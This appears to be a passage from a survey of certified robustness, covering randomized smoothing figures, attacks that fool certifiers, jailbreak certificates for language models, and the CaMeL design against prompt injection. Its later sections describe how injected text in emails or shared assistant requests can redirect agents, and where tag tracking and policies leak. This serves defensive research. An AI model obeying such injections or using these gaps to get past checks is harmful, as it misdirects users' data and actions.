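The table compares the share of images a model classifies correctly with the share for which it also has a certificate at the given radius. "Smoothing with a denoiser" uses an image-generating network to remove most of the noise before classification. Its figures come from Sun and colleagues.

| Method | Images | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
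|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 67% | 49% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 57% | 37% |
| Smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 2.0 | 57% | 19% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% |
| Smoothing with a denoiser, σ = 0.5 | ImageNet | 1.0 | 74.4% | 52.4% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 0.14 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LipNeXt | ImageNet | 1.0 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
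| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| LipNeXt | CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 92.7% | 55.8% |

Certified accuracy has risen a good deal since 2019, but certifying large radii still greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, because the noise that allows a larger radius also makes the image harder to recognise. On CIFAR-10, the denoising method with noise of σ = 0.25 has an ordinary accuracy of 86.6% but certifies no images at radius 1.0. With σ = 1.0, it certifies 19.3% of images at that radius, but its ordinary accuracy drops to 48.0%.

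Sun and colleagues tried to reduce this trade-off by choosing σ separately for each image. A second smoothed network sets σ, so an attacker can't change it within the certified radius. Their method mostly beat an earlier one with the same aim. On ImageNet, though, the denoising method with a fixed σ of 0.5 did slightly better than theirs at every radius they list up to 1.5. Theirs did better only at 2.0, where it reached 17.0% and the fixed version certifies nothing.

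Smoothing is also slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet photograph. Sun and colleagues took 14 seconds for standard smoothing on a CIFAR-10 image, with newer hardware and only 10,000 copies. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from calculating part of the noise's effect instead of sampling it. A company could skip the certificate and take a vote over 100 copies, which took 0.15 seconds in 2019, but then it wouldn't know the radius for that image. LipNeXt certifies an image with a single run of the network, and the result has no sampling error.

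### Attacks from outside the certified set

An attacker who can't succeed within the certified radius may go outside it. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) does this with the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that are large in total but hard to notice, such as smooth patches of light and shade. Instead of limiting distance, the attack penalises shifts in average colour, abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and unequal changes to red, green and blue. It also averages over noisy copies of the image, because nearly all of them must get the same wrong class.

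The altered images received certificates for the wrong label. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, their average certified radius was 0.65, compared with 0.47 for unaltered images, so the wrong labels looked safer than the correct ones. On ImageNet, the altered images had smaller radii than the originals at the two higher noise levels, for example 0.38 compared with 0.61. The ImageNet attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, so a fuller search might have found larger radii.

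Each certificate's mathematical guarantee still holds under this attack, so no image within the radius gets a different label. But the certificate does not show whether the label is right or whether somebody has already altered the image. A classifier that labelled every picture a cat would get a certificate for all of them. *Position* therefore warns that the word "guarantee" can lead users to drop other precautions. It also recommends showing certificates only to trusted people, since they reveal where adversarial examples cannot be. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) uses this information to guide an attack.

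### Errors between the proof and the program

The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, built a one-pixel classifier that subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back and answers "yes" if the result equals the input. With exact arithmetic it would always answer "yes". On a computer, it always answered "yes" for noisy copies of 210/255, but for only 46% of noisy copies of 0. Smoothing certified that the majority answer would stay the same within 1.26 of 210/255, but at 0, which is only 0.82 away, the majority answer was "no".

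Voráček and Hein extended the trick to CIFAR-10. Their classifier had certificates of radius 3 for all 1,000 test images, but each image had an adversarial example within a distance of 1. They found no substantial errors in the certificates of ordinary classifiers, and their corrected procedure requires almost no extra computation for images.

Other methods have had similar trouble. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a published program that rounded its equivalent of $K$ down to 0 for a network with tiny weights, and so certified every answer against changes of any size. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect details of the machine running them, such as the order in which it adds numbers. These networks misled every verifier they tested. An attacker can also tamper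 with the random number generator that supplies the noise, and the altered generator in *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) still passed NIST's official tests.

Most of these cases require a dishonest supplier or access to the defender's computer. They matter most to a regulator or customer who relies on someone else's certificates. An honest developer has more reason to worry about an ordinary bug, like the one that rounded $K$ to 0.

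### Certificates for text

Small changes to a photograph usually preserve its meaning, but adding the single word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning. A paraphrase can also change every word of a sentence without changing what it means. Researchers have still tried several ways to measure the distance between texts. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another, and smooths the classifier by deleting random parts of the text instead of adding Gaussian noise. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) looks for certificates that require less computation, and its baseline for edit distance needs about 2,000 runs of the model for each text.

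*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) repeatedly hides random parts of a prompt and takes a vote on whether the rest is harmful. Suppose the model sees 5 of 20 words each time. A single changed word appears in 25% of the samples, so it can shift the vote by at most 25 percentage points, and an 80% majority survives. Two changed words can shift the vote by about 45 points, which is enough to overturn that majority, so the guarantee no longer holds. An attacker who writes a new prompt from scratch can change more words than the guarantee covers.

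SmoothLLM, a defence against jailbreak suffixes, also runs the model on several randomly altered copies of the prompt. If each copy has an 80% chance of being harmless, at least five of ten copies will be harmless 99.4% of the time. But the certificate in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) assumes that a jailbreak stops working once a certain number of characters in the suffix have changed. A new kind of attack could violate this assumption.

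*Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage* (2026) proves that, in a formal model, deciding whether no jailbreak exists is co-NP-complete. Anyone can confirm a jailbreak by running it, but unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is wrong, some systems with no jailbreak will also have no short, easily checked proof of that. The result concerns the hardest cases, so particular systems may still be easy to certify.

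### Separating instructions from data

Instead of proving something about a language model, a designer can assume that attackers will fool it and limit the consequences. Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues did this for prompt injection in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which introduced CaMeL. It builds on Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern, in which one model plans and another reads untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a proposed extension, describes the parts:

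- A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
- A quarantined model reads emails, web pages and other outside text and extracts the values that the plan asks for. It can't use any tools.
- An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It tags each value with where it came from and who may read it.
- Before each tool call, a policy checks the tags and allows or denies the call.

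For example, a user might ask her assistant to send a report to the address in Bob's last email. The plan is to find the email, extract the address and send the report. An injection in the email can't add a step, because the model that wrote the plan never reads the email. The injection could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address. In that case, the policy uses the tags to check who may read the report, and blocks the message if that address isn't included.

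The separation guarantees that outside text can't give the planning model new instructions, and the policies restrict where data may go. Unlike prompting defences and detectors, neither depends on a model resisting the attack.

According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace that Nasr and colleagues also used, and its task performance is comparable to that of other systems. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the reduction in completed tasks "comparatively modest".

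Such defences can block much more useful work in other settings. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) tested a rule modelled on CaMeL and a related system, FIDES, on actions such as payments, where the important details come from outside documents. The rule refused any action whose decisive details came only from untrusted sources. In that test it was safe, but it allowed no actions. Such a rule may make an assistant useless for paying invoices, though it has little effect when the user names the recipient herself.

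### What the separation leaves open

CaMeL controls what actions the system takes, but an attacker may only want to change the text the user reads. In the earlier cake recipe example, the quarantined model could still put the flour advertisement in its summary, and CaMeL would let the user see it because showing the summary is part of the plan.

Tag tracking has gaps too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes one that arises when a program changes a value only if a secret condition is true. If the condition is false, the value stays the same and gets no tag, even though the lack of change reveals that the condition was false. Most systems of this kind allow this one-bit leak. Designers also relax the rules on purpose to keep a system usable, and *The LLMbda Calculus* argues that reviewers should examine those exceptions most closely. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that some Python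 features make it hard to check a plan's data flows in advance.

A policy that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several permitted calls. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, a formal language for rules about the order of events, so that a program can check a whole plan before running it.

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* deals with several assistants working together. One assistant might read a poisoned database entry and pass it on in a request to an email assistant. If the email assistant's planning model treats that request as trusted, the injection reaches the one model that should never see it. This can happen even when each assistant follows its own rules correctly, because the second assistant mistakenly counts the first as a user.

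In a further test, *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* used an adaptive white-box attacker who could rewrite one source, disguise copies of it and revise the attack after each refusal. The attacker beat the CaMeL-style rule in all 2,000 simulated cases, although the rule still blocked one family of attacks. The paper's own defence, which requires agreement between independent sources, never failed. The researchers tested their own version of CaMeL's rule on a task that suits their defence, so they did not break CaMeL itself. On AgentDojo, their defence would always refuse to act because each fact there has only one source.

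### Which parts still need attacks

Certified systems still need attack testing, but less of it, and mostly outside the certified radius. A developer with a valid certificate doesn't have to search for adversarial examples within the radius to estimate robust accuracy, but running PGD there is still a useful check on the software. Unless it came from the small sampling error that smoothing allows, a single successful attack would mean that the proof or the program is wrong. Beyond the radius the certificate no longer applies, and only adaptive attacks can show how quickly the model fails.

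The hardest part of Nasr and colleagues' work was finding text that fools a model. A tester of CaMeL can skip this step, because the design already assumes that some text will fool its quarantined model. She can choose that model's answers herself and check whether any of them leads to a forbidden action. If one does, the fault is in the tags, the interpreter or the policies. The interpreter is ordinary code, so developers can inspect it, repair it for every input at once and perhaps prove parts of it correct.

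Policies need more attention, because each company writes its own to suit its tools. The tester should look for harm that the policies permit, including false summaries and tool calls that are harmless individually but harmful in sequence. She should also trace every route text can take to the planning model, and repeat this whenever the company connects a new tool or another assistant.
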